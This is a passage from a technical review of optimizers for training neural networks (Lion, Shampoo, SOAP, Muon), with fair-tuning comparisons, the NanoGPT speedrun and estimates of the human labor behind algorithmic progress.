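Some poor results for Lion probably come from using AdamW's settings. The best weight decay in Wen and colleagues' tests was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. *PowerStep* (2026) reports that Lion nearly matched AdamW's loss on an 8-billion-parameter model at the low learning rate its inventors recommend, but became unstable at AdamW's rate. Batch size also matters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists Lion among the methods that gain from larger batches, consistent with the original paper.

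Google adopted Lion for the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *FlashOptim* (2026), a project to reduce optimizer memory, includes a version of Lion. However, Wen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers had not widely adopted any of the newer optimizers for pre-training large language models, except for a Muon variant in Kimi K2. The open models of 2026 described earlier use AdamW or Muon.

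### Theory written afterwards

Lion came without an explanation, and theorists supplied one within about a year. It follows from rearranging the update:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t+\eta_t\lambda\left(-\frac{\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}{\lambda}\right).$$

The new weights are a weighted average of the old weights and a point whose coordinates are all $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$. A weight that starts between these limits can therefore never leave them. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) credits a 2024 paper with showing that Lion in effect solves

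$$\min_w L(w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |w_i|\le \frac1\lambda\ \text{ for every weight } i .$$

*Lions and Muons* (2025) proves that Lion is a special case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a classical algorithm for constrained optimization. At each step, the method uses the current gradient to estimate which point within the constraints is best, then moves part of the way there.

This account makes weight decay part of the problem that Lion solves, but it does little to explain why Lion should be faster than AdamW. According to *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024), Lion's guaranteed rate of convergence is the same as that of plain stochastic gradient descent. The limits on the weights also don't always matter. With Chen and colleagues' settings, they were 0.1 for the augmented Vision Transformer but 100 for the 7.5-billion-parameter language model, far larger than weights normally get.

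The theory of Lion has also helped theorists understand Muon, an optimizer that people designed. *Lions and Muons* shows that Muon is the same method with a limit on each weight matrix as a whole instead of on single weights, and *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) analyzes Muon with a generalized form of Lion.

### How much of Lion came from the search

Jeremy Bernstein and colleagues had already used the sign operation in signSGD and in a version with a running average, often called Signum, both published in 2018. *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Language Models* (2024) describes Lion as a close variant of Signum. Lion has two constants instead of Signum's one. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the second constant by training the augmented Vision Transformer with only one. Accuracy was 79.54 percent with the constant set to 0.9 and 79.90 percent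 with 0.99, compared with 80.12 for AdamW and 80.77 for Lion. The second constant therefore added about 0.9 points to the better of the two single-constant results, which moved the rule from slightly below AdamW to slightly above it.

Signum alone achieves most of what Adam does. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) reports that carefully tuned Signum closed 96 percent of the perplexity gap between plain gradient descent with momentum and Adam on a 160-million-parameter language model, though Adam matched Signum's perplexity with three quarters of the training budget.

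The search also began close to this answer because it started from AdamW. Replacing the average of squares in AdamW's denominator with the square of the average gradient gives exactly the sign of that average, and the raw program computed it this way. But people had known both AdamW and signSGD for years without publishing this combination, so the search deserves credit for it. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also produced a sign-based rule, which kept some of Adam's terms. That makes Lion look less like a fluke, although the later search used training runs of only 500 steps.

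Lion is best counted as a joint product of people and search. People chose the functions, the starting program, the larger tests and the final candidate, which they then rewrote. Even if the search gets all the credit, Lion is a crossover only in a narrow sense, for some vision models trained with large batches. It avoided VeLO's trouble with size, training a 7.5-billion-parameter model without becoming unstable, but most of its advantage over hand-designed optimizers did not carry over to large language models.

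The search space also limited what evolution could find. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it favored rules similar to popular existing ones and lacked the functions for more advanced methods. Their list of functions has no matrix multiplication, which Muon needs to treat a weight matrix as a whole. The search therefore could not have produced Muon, which several developers now use in place of AdamW, no matter how long it ran.

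## Optimizers derived from theory: Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

AdamW and Lion treat a layer's weights as a list of separate numbers. But a layer multiplies its input by a whole matrix of weights, so a change to one weight can reinforce or cancel a change to another. The human-designed optimizers Shampoo, SOAP and Muon account for this by using matrix multiplication in the update. SOAP and Muon both grew out of Shampoo. Several of the strongest open models now use Muon for most of their weights, and no searched or learned optimizer has reached that level of use.

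All three are easiest to understand through the singular value decomposition, which splits a gradient matrix into three factors:

$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} .$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the layer's input, and the columns of $U$ are matching perpendicular directions in its output. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the gradient links each input direction to its output direction. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, a plain gradient step changes the layer almost entirely in those directions.

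### Shampoo

Vineet Gupta, Tomer Koren and Yoram Singer published Shampoo in 2018 as an affordable version of a theoretical ideal. The ideal optimizer would record how the gradients of every pair of weights vary together, and multiply the gradient by the inverse square root of that record. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the record would hold about 280 trillion numbers. Adam keeps only the entries that pair each weight with itself. Shampoo keeps two much smaller matrices, one for the rows of the gradient $G_t$ and one for its columns. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, a study from NVIDIA, write them as running averages:

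$$L_t=\beta L_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,G_tG_t^{\top},\qquad R_t=\beta R_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,G_t^{\top}G_t .$$

The update then multiplies the gradient on both sides:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4} .$$

To take an inverse fourth root, the program finds the matrix's eigenvectors (the directions that the matrix only stretches) and replaces each stretch factor $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{-1/4}$. The fourth root makes the step independent of the gradient's overall size, as in Adam. If every gradient doubles, $L$ and $R$ become four times larger and each inverse fourth root shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so together they cancel the doubling.

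In practice, users changed much of this. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that later work got better results with inverse square roots. With these roots, the gradient's size no longer cancels out of the step. Users often correct for this by grafting, which takes the direction of the step from Shampoo and its length from another optimizer, usually Adam. The roots can also be numerically unstable. The computation they need grows with the cube of a layer's width, so many versions split large matrices into blocks and treat each separately.

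### SOAP

Nikhil Vyas and colleagues introduced SOAP in 2024. They had noticed that Shampoo with inverse square roots closely resembles Adafactor, the memory-saving relative of Adam, running in a rotated coordinate system. The axes of this system are the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$. SOAP keeps the rotation and runs Adam there instead:

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,Q_L\,\mathrm{Adam}\big(Q_L^{\top}G_tQ_R\big)\,Q_R^{\top} ,$$

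where the columns of $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are the eigenvectors. In the rotated system, the rows and columns of the gradient are roughly uncorrelated, so it does less harm to treat each entry separately. If both rotations do nothing, SOAP is exactly Adam.

SOAP needs much more memory than Adam. For an $n \times n$ matrix, Adam stores $2n^2$ numbers. SOAP also stores $L$, $R$, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$, for a total of $6n^2$. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, SOAP stores more than five times as many numbers as Adam.

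### Muon

Suppose Shampoo keeps no running averages, so that $L=GG^{\top}$ and $R=G^{\top}G$. Substituting $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ gives $L=U\Sigma^2U^{\top}$ and $R=V\Sigma^2V^{\top}$, and the update becomes

$$L^{-1/4}GR^{-1/4}=\big(U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^{\top}\big)\big(U\Sigma V^{\top}\big)\big(V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^{\top}\big)=UV^{\top} .$$

All the singular values cancel, leaving only the directions, each with strength 1. Qiu and colleagues credit this result to Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. An optimizer can therefore get Shampoo's effect, at least for a single gradient, without storing $L$ and $R$ or taking their roots.

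Bernstein and Newhouse also explained why $UV^{\top}$ is a sensible step. Limiting how much an update can change the layer's output, for any input of a given length, is equivalent to capping the update's largest singular value. Among all updates under that cap, $UV^{\top}$ gives the largest decrease in loss predicted from the gradient.

Keller Jordan and colleagues, including Bernstein and Newhouse, built Muon around this step in 2024. They apply it to a running total of gradients instead of a single one. In the form that Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use in *MONA*, Muon computes

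$$M_t=\mu M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad O_t=\mathrm{NS}(M_t),\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\big(\gamma O_t+\lambda W_t\big) .$$

The function $\mathrm{NS}$ is the Newton–Schulz iteration, which approximates $UV^{\top}$ using only matrix multiplications, an operation at which GPUs are very fast. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get $X_0$, and then repeats

$$X_{k+1}=aX_k+b\,(X_kX_k^{\top})X_k+c\,(X_kX_k^{\top})^2X_k ,$$

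usually five times, with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. Each repetition leaves the directions in $U$ and $V$ alone and changes every singular value $\sigma$ to $a\sigma+b\sigma^3+c\sigma^5$. For small values the first term dominates, so weak directions grow more than threefold per repetition.

For an $m \times n$ matrix, the factor $\gamma=0.2\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$ sets the step size. A matrix whose singular values are all 1 has entries of typical size $1/\sqrt{\max(m,n)}$, so the scaled update has entries of about 0.2, similar to AdamW's. Developers can then reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI added this scaling and the weight decay in 2025 to make Muon work on large models.

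### A two-by-two example

Take the gradient

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix} .$$

The gradient matrix has one strong direction, $(1,1)$, with singular value 9, and one weak direction, $(1,-1)$, with singular value 1. Without running averages, Adam and Lion both replace each entry with its sign, which gives a matrix of four ones. Its singular values are 2 and 0, so the update moves the layer only in the strong direction.

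For Shampoo, $L$ and $R$ are both

$$GG^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}41&40\\40&41\end{pmatrix} ,$$

which stretches the strong direction by 81 and the weak one by 1. Their inverse fourth roots are $1/3$ and 1. The strong direction therefore gets $\tfrac13\times9\times\tfrac13=1$ and the weak one gets 1, so the update is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SOAP rotates $G$ into a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1, Adam scales both to 1, and rotating back again gives the identity.

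Muon approximates the same answer. The Newton–Schulz iteration starts by dividing $G$ by $\sqrt{82}$, and the two singular values then change as follows.

| Repetition | Strong direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The ratio between the two directions falls from 9 to about 1, but the values never settle at 1 because the three constants add up to 0.70. Very weak directions stay far below 1. Five repetitions multiply a tiny singular value by at most $3.4445^5\approx485$, so one that starts at 0.0001 reaches only about 0.05. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) calls this the method's key limitation.

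### Memory and time per step

*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) compares the optimizers on language models and proposes FOAM, a version of SOAP that needs fewer computing resources. The results for models with 760 million parameters were as follows.

| Optimizer | Final loss | Optimizer memory, relative to AdamW | Time per step, relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
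| AdamW | 2.847 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 2.25 | 1.17 |

Muon's loss is only 1.4 percent lower than AdamW's, but a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. Qiu and colleagues note that if loss scales as compute to the power $-0.05$, as some studies estimate, a 2 percent change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40 percent in compute. By the same rule, Muon's advantage here corresponds to almost 30 percent in compute. A slightly mistuned learning rate can therefore create or hide a large apparent speed-up.

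### The AlgoPerf competition

Shampoo's best-known success came in AlgoPerf, an MLCommons competition whose workloads Rezk and colleagues had used to test VeLO. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the results. Ten teams entered 18 training algorithms, and the organizers timed how long each algorithm took to train each of eight networks to a set accuracy or error on identical hardware. In the track that allowed tuning, a team supplied one range of settings for all eight tasks. The organizers tried five settings per task, counted the fastest, and took the median of five such rounds. They also ran altered versions of some tasks, for example with a different activation function, to catch entries that had overfitted the benchmark.

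A version of Shampoo that spreads its work over several GPUs won this track. It was about 28 percent faster on average than a tuned NAdamW baseline, but its margin over the runner-up was only about 2 percent. It won because it was reliable across tasks. It reached the target on seven of the eight and coped with all the altered versions, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. It was the fastest entry on just two tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. According to *Purifying Shampoo* (2025), the winning entry also took its step sizes from Adam, so it was partly a hybrid.

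### Fair tuning and larger models

Several papers on new optimizers had claimed to halve the compute needed to train language models. Wen and colleagues suspected that the AdamW baselines in these papers were too weak. They found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as those claimed for the new optimizers.

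Wen and colleagues therefore tuned AdamW and ten rivals one setting at a time until no change helped, on models of 130 to 520 million parameters. To measure speed, they fitted AdamW's final loss $\ell$ at each model size as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\ell(D)=\alpha D^{-B}+\beta .$$

If Muon reached a given loss with 10 billion tokens and AdamW would have needed 13 billion according to the curve, the speed-up was 1.3. No optimizer achieved a speed-up above 1.4. Muon, SOAP and a third matrix-based method, Kron, reached about 1.3, while the optimizers that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2. Muon was the best with small amounts of data, but SOAP and Kron overtook it at eight times the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

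The advantage also shrank with model size. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and no better than NAdamW. Models trained with Muon averaged 67.0 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 67.2 percent for AdamW. Wen and colleagues predicted from a fit to 16 runs that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If so, Muon's advantage would be another gain that disappears with scale.

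Qiu and colleagues replied that the cause was more likely the settings than the optimizer. At 1.2 billion parameters, Wen's team had extrapolated the settings from smaller models and checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW. Qiu's team instead used μP, the theory that also improved learned optimizers, to work out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with a layer's width, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up quickly vanished when the team carried settings over to larger models in the usual way. Poor scaling of the settings is therefore enough to produce the decline Wen's team saw, though this does not prove that Wen's settings were wrong.

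### NVIDIA's tests on larger models

Khona and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models far larger than the size at which Wen and colleagues had predicted Muon would fall behind. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. When both optimizers used batches of 25 million tokens, Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW and had fewer loss spikes.

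| Test (30-billion-parameter model) | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 54.5 | 58.2 |
| Coding, average | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| Math, average | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| Common sense, average | 81.9 | 82.4 |

The team used AdamW's learning rate for Muon instead of tuning a separate one, and rescaled Muon's updates to the same typical size as AdamW's. This is unlikely to have favored Muon. Results were more mixed for a second model, with 72 billion parameters. Muon raised the coding average from 59.0 to 63.5 but lowered the math average from 84.0 to 80.8. That comparison is also harder to interpret, because the Muon run used batches twice as large and increased their size gradually at the start.

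The main practical reason to switch to Muon may be that it handles large batches better. Beyond a certain batch size, each extra token helps less. In Khona and colleagues' tests, AdamW performed worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP still trained well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. They suggest that AdamW's average of squared gradients becomes poorly calibrated when gradients contain little noise, but they did not test this directly.

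SOAP first needed repairs, because its standard code recalculates the eigenvectors only about every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient when it does. On a model with 621 million parameters this caused oscillations that died down, but on one with 8 billion it made training diverge. The team fixed the problem by recalculating the eigenvectors at every step with the current gradient, and by estimating $L$ and $R$ in a more stable way. The repaired version had a slightly lower loss than Muon for most of the run. Training had therefore diverged only at the larger scale, even though people had designed the optimizer and understood its theory.

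### Where the advantage varies

The benefit also depends on the task. In *OmniOpt* (2026), Li, Pan and colleagues tested optimizers on image classification and on language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with four architectures and texts of 256 to 32,000 tokens. No optimizer was best on every measure, and rankings changed with model size, text length and type of data. Matrix-based methods carried over most reliably between architectures and tasks but took substantially longer per step. *Beyond Adam* (2026), a study of networks that predict the forces between atoms, found that Muon beat AdamW on a solid crystal but did consistently worse on liquid water, while SOAP beat AdamW on both.

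For language models, final loss may understate Muon's benefit. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 193 billion tokens, a model size and amount of data at which Wen and colleagues had found no gain on benchmarks. They then fine-tuned the models to follow instructions. The average score on six benchmarks was 22.0 percent with AdamW in both stages, 24.7 percent with Muon only in pre-training, and 27.6 percent with Muon in both. The team repeated the fine-tuning three times, but its reported spread excludes variation between pre-training runs, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

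In the same study, fine-tuning with Muon scored higher than fine-tuning with AdamW on five of six existing Llama and Qwen models, all pre-trained with AdamW, although most of the differences were small. This removes one possible reason for laboratories to stay with AdamW, which is that models pre-trained with it would have to keep using it.

### Which strong models use Muon

Papers still often call AdamW the dominant optimizer, which was largely accurate for language models up to 2025, with Kimi K2 as the exception. Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, list the optimizers used to train prominent language models, including the 28 that scored highest on a public index. Developers did not disclose the optimizer for many of these models, but every disclosed optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon.

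Muon has become common among the newest large open models. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for V4, and *DeepSeek-V4* gives faster convergence and better stability as the reasons. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also list GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, among the models trained with Muon. Including the developers of Kimi K3 and the Qwen model described earlier, four developers have used it. AdamW is also still used for new models, such as the K2-Horizon models.

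None of these developers has dropped AdamW entirely. Muon works only on matrices, and a network also contains vectors, such as biases and normalization weights. DeepSeek uses AdamW for these, for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and for the layer that predicts the next token. Kimi K2's developers also had to adapt Muon. Their variant, MuonClip, limits attention scores that would otherwise grow until training fails. DeepSeek did not need this limit because its architecture normalizes the queries and keys.

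### How much of Muon's success the theory explains

"Derived from theory" describes Shampoo better than Muon. Muon's target, $UV^{\top}$, came from Bernstein and Newhouse's result, but Jordan and colleagues refined the optimizer in a public contest to train small networks as fast as possible. The constants in the Newton–Schulz iteration reflect this. They raise weak directions quickly but leave the result inexact, whereas constants chosen for accuracy would add up to 1. Jordan's argument was more practical than the theory of capped updates. According to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), he was concerned that ordinary updates push weight matrices toward using only a few directions, as the matrix of four ones does in the example above.

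Muon's approximation of $UV^{\top}$ does little harm. Huang (2026), in *How Much Orthogonalization Does Muon Need?*, trained a small GPT-2 model with several approximations and with the exact $UV^{\top}$, and the final losses were nearly the same. A cruder iteration with 10 large matrix multiplications instead of 15 also stayed within about 0.001 of Muon's loss on models with one to four billion parameters. But Khona and colleagues found a slightly lower loss with the exact calculation on a 30-billion-parameter model, so accuracy may matter a little at larger sizes.

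Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, went further and tested whether the singular values need to be equal at all. Their family of optimizers, Freon, uses the update

$$(GG^{\top})^{-c}\,G ,$$

which changes each singular value from $\sigma$ to $\sigma^{1-2c}$. Setting $c=0$ gives the plain gradient and $c=1/2$ gives Muon. On GPT-2 models, values of $c$ around $2/3$ worked about as well as Muon or slightly better. In the two-by-two example, this would give the strong direction a strength of 0.48 and the weak one a strength of 1. No limit on the update's size that depends only on its singular values can produce such a step, because it reverses their order. They also built a deliberately absurd optimizer, Kaon, which replaces the singular values with random noise. It nearly matched Muon.

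Shumaylov and colleagues propose that Muon works because it makes the step size easy to choose. In a simplified model, they calculated the best step size at each step. Plain gradient descent then beat Muon's kind of update, but only with a step size that varied wildly between steps, which nobody could plan in advance. The best step size for Muon's update stayed almost constant. *Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that evening out the singular values raises the highest learning rate at which training is stable, because a single very large singular value no longer sets the limit.

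These results count against the claim that $UV^{\top}$ is the uniquely right update, but not against updating each weight matrix as a whole. Muon, Freon and Kaon all stop the strongest directions from dominating, and an optimizer that treats each weight separately cannot control those directions. When Shumaylov and colleagues deleted the largest 5 percent of singular values from a plain gradient step, training improved but remained worse than with Muon. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) attributes Muon's advantage over AdamW on a toy arithmetic task to orthogonalization. The evidence against the usual explanation also comes from small models, and nobody has trained a large one with Kaon.

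The theory therefore helped in practice mainly by leading people to a better set of possible updates, which Lion's search space had left out, even if it did not identify the best one in the set. In Wen and colleagues' tests on small models, the matrix-based optimizers as a group did better than the other family, and most differences within each family were modest. Similarly, with DARTS, the choice of search space mattered more than the choice of architecture within it.

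## The research community as a distributed search

For every human-designed architecture or optimizer that others adopt, such as the Transformer or Muon, people try many that fail. Some researchers therefore describe the whole field as a large search, in which thousands of people vary published designs, test the variants and keep what others can reproduce. If they are right, automated architecture search has been competing with a larger, older search by people rather than with individual designers.

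Machine learning researchers have long joked that a student who adjusts a model by hand until the score improves is doing "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent. In *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019), a critique whose subtitle uses a version of the phrase, Oguzhan Gencoglu and colleagues objected that researchers often form a hypothesis after seeing the results and leave out failed experiments. The statistician David Donoho gave a more favorable account in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), arguing that a field advances quickly once its members share data and code and compete on common tasks.

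### How it differs from architecture search

Nobody fixes the research community's search space in advance. NASNet's controller chose among 13 operations, whereas a researcher can invent an operation, change the loss or rewrite the GPU code. Researchers also use theory to decide what to try. Bernstein and Newhouse's result gave Muon's designers a reason to test $UV^{\top}$, an update that a program mutating formulas at random would be unlikely to reach.

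A typical architecture search scores its candidates at one small size, while teams with different code and data may test a published idea at several sizes. Publication alone is weak evidence that an idea works. Most of the published Transformer changes that Narang and colleagues retested brought no clear benefit. Reuse is stronger evidence, because a laboratory that puts a new component into an expensive model loses a lot of money if the gain is not real.

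Reuse also favors whatever runs well on existing machines. Sara Hooker named this bias in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had backpropagation and deep convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but large networks became practical only after people repurposed graphics chips built for video games. Hooker warned that more specialized chips could worsen the bias by making unusual ideas more expensive to try.

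The hardware lottery affects searched and hand-made designs alike, so it cannot by itself explain why hand-made designs lead. But it favors whichever design is already established. For example, VeLO ran far more slowly than Adam until Janson and colleagues wrote custom GPU code for it.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most of the community's search leaves no complete record, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has kept one since May 2024. Contestants edit a shared program so that it trains a small language model to a fixed quality in less time. The main track began with the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design with 124 million parameters. The program must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text using eight H100 GPUs. The track's rules, in the guide *modded nanogpt*, require statistical evidence at the level $p<0.01$ that the program reaches this target, and allow almost anything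 else. A second track began with a 350-million-parameter model and has a target loss of 2.92. A third, which Prime Intellect used to test AI agents, fixes the model, data and architecture and lets contestants change the optimizer.

A record from January 2026 shows how the checks work. ClassicLarry (2026), in *New Record*, added a table of vectors for pairs of neighboring tokens. The program turns each pair into a row number with a simple formula, called a hash, and adds that row's vector to the input of every layer. Six training runs ended with an average loss of 3.27757 and a standard deviation of 0.00124, which gives

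$$t=\frac{3.28-3.27757}{0.00124/\sqrt{6}}\approx 4.8,\qquad p=0.0025 .$$

If the program's true average were 3.28, results this good would turn up about once in 400 attempts. Because machines differ in speed, ClassicLarry also reran the previous record program on the same hardware. The old program took 104.1 seconds and the new one took 98.4. The contest subtracted the difference of 5.6 seconds from the previous record's official time of 104.9 to get a new record of 99.3.

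The gain was so large that ClassicLarry suspected the model was somehow seeing the answers. When random tokens replaced the training text, the loss stayed near 10.8, the value expected from uniform guessing among about 50,000 tokens ($\ln 50{,}304\approx10.8$), whereas a leak could have pushed it lower. Another contributor then reported that the new table made an older component unnecessary, but withdrew the claim after more runs showed that the first result, from a single GPU, had been lucky.

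In April 2026, METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the contest's first 77 records. The 36 contributors to these records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and inventions a factor of 1.6. These factors multiply, so most of the speed-up came from research done elsewhere. Inventions became more common later, making up a third of the records after the first 20.

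Shallow and moderate ideas together gave a factor of about 21, which leaves only about 1.5 for deeper ones. One record made training 30 percent faster mainly by adopting a new PyTorch tool for attention. One analyst working with an AI model assigned these labels, and the line between an adaptation and an invention is partly subjective. The official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to an AI agent and a person.

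Architecture changes dominated at first, then attention and the division of work among GPUs, and later optimizers and low-level GPU code. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) estimates that, over one stretch of the contest, changes to the model and its training saved roughly 19 seconds in total and engineering saved roughly 9.

Muon, the contest's best-known product, was introduced in the third record. It was the only invention among the first 20 records. Contestants' later refinements to it brought much smaller gains. A replacement for the Newton–Schulz iteration cut the time by 0.3 percent, and a variant called NorMuon cut it by 0.6 percent.

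### The cost of a 1 percent improvement

METR estimated in July 2026 how much human labor these gains require. Two prolific contributors recalled spending an average of about 24 hours on each of six of their records. Together, those records improved the time by 9.8 percent, so each 1 percent took about 14 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the labor behind every record from the code changes and discussions, which gave 10 hours per 1 percent. The model's estimates were too low on the six records with human estimates, so METR multiplied its figures by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1 percent, which METR rounded to $2,500.

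Because the correction rests on only six records, METR's range for it is wide. It runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900. The estimate also leaves out the research behind imported ideas. One of the two contributors had spent roughly a further 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about the contest. By comparison, METR's total for everyone's work on all the records up to April 2026 is 1,650 hours.

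Contributors spent most of their time on experiments that failed. One tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas, and the one that worked, a new form of attention, cut training time by 3.1 percent. Three Yale students ran dozens of failed experiments with optimizers, activation functions and schedules before they saved 0.6 seconds, as one of them recounts in djdumpling (2026), *modded nanoGPT WR*.

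Dozens of trials is still very few by the standards of automated search; Zoph and Le's controller trained 12,800 networks. The two contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, and one said "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both also chose their changes deliberately. One looked through trained weights for oddities, such as a weight stuck at zero, and formed a hypothesis before running anything. The other read widely and looked for ideas with a theoretical justification. However, both were among the contest's most successful entrants, and including people who tried and never set a record would bring the average down.

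The cost of each 1 percent has also stayed surprisingly steady. METR compared it with a standard model of research,

$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=R\,A^{-\beta} ,$$

where $A$ is the speed reached so far, $R$ the research effort and $\beta$ a measure of how quickly further gains get harder. As training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, $A$ doubled, but a 1 percent gain cost about the same at both ends. That makes $2^{\beta}$ roughly 1 and $\beta$ roughly 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

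An open search space may be part of the reason, because a new component gives people more things to improve. ClassicLarry's table of token pairs led to later records from calculating the row numbers on the GPU, sending less data between GPUs and changing how the table stores its vectors. Sending less data had looked like a failure at first, when a contributor's early version made training about 1.5 seconds slower and a better one was still 0.2 seconds slower than the original code. ClassicLarry had warned in the same discussion that "in an execution driven field, negative results are close to meaningless". People may abandon a good idea after one poor implementation, which is also a weakness of the community's search.

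### From 67 seconds to 6.7

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025, when the time stood at 214 seconds. Dozens of steps, none of which cut the time by more than 8.1 percent, brought it down to 67.6 seconds. A single entry then reached 39.9 seconds by combining several changes, including less precise arithmetic, a shallower network, new optimizer code and a table with 84.6 million rows for short token sequences. On October 28, 2026, Brunborg announced a run of 6.7 seconds. This is Brunborg's own figure, and a run becomes an official record only when the maintainers merge it into the contest's repository.

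The GPUs had been doing nearly all the work, so Brunborg used the mostly idle CPUs to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. For a given sequence of tokens, the table lists the tokens that most often came next. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

The effect is greatest on passages that the table contains and the network has probably never seen. The test text includes lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the table's source text. On these passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, compared with 0.03 to 0.19 for Brunborg's. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, that probability typically rises from between 1 and 3 percent to between 83 and 97 percent.

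Most of the overall gain comes from ordinary text and stock phrases, according to Brunborg, so the method would probably help on other web pages too. But we learn little from it about how to train a network faster. The contest uses loss on web text to measure how much a model has learned, and a lookup table lowers that loss without the network learning more. The advantage should also shrink for a large model trained on trillions of tokens, which will already have learned many stock phrases and famous quotations. Lookup tables may still be useful at scale. ClassicLarry's smaller table was partly inspired by Engram, a related idea from DeepSeek.

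Some smaller gains were tied more directly to the test. One record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out tokens that could not come next, but only when measuring the loss. Other gains have carried over to nanochat, a separate project for training small models, and many of its latest improvements came from the speedrun. Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), reported in January that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on 22 tests for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

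### Where algorithmic progress came from

The speedrun measures progress at one small model size. For the field as a whole, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues took the total gain over the same years to be about 22,000-fold and tried to trace it to particular inventions. They removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time, and these accounted for less than a factor of 10. Adding estimates from other papers still left the total below 100. They could account for most of the rest only by training models at several sizes. The largest part came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads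 text one token at a time, to Transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

The power laws used earlier for two invented designs show how this can happen. If the old design's loss is $a_1C^{-k_1}$ and the new one's is $a_2C^{-k_2}$, then the compute $C_1$ that the old design needs to match the new one at compute $C_2$ satisfies

$$\frac{C_1}{C_2}=\left(\frac{a_1}{a_2}\right)^{1/k_1} C_2^{\,k_2/k_1-1} .$$

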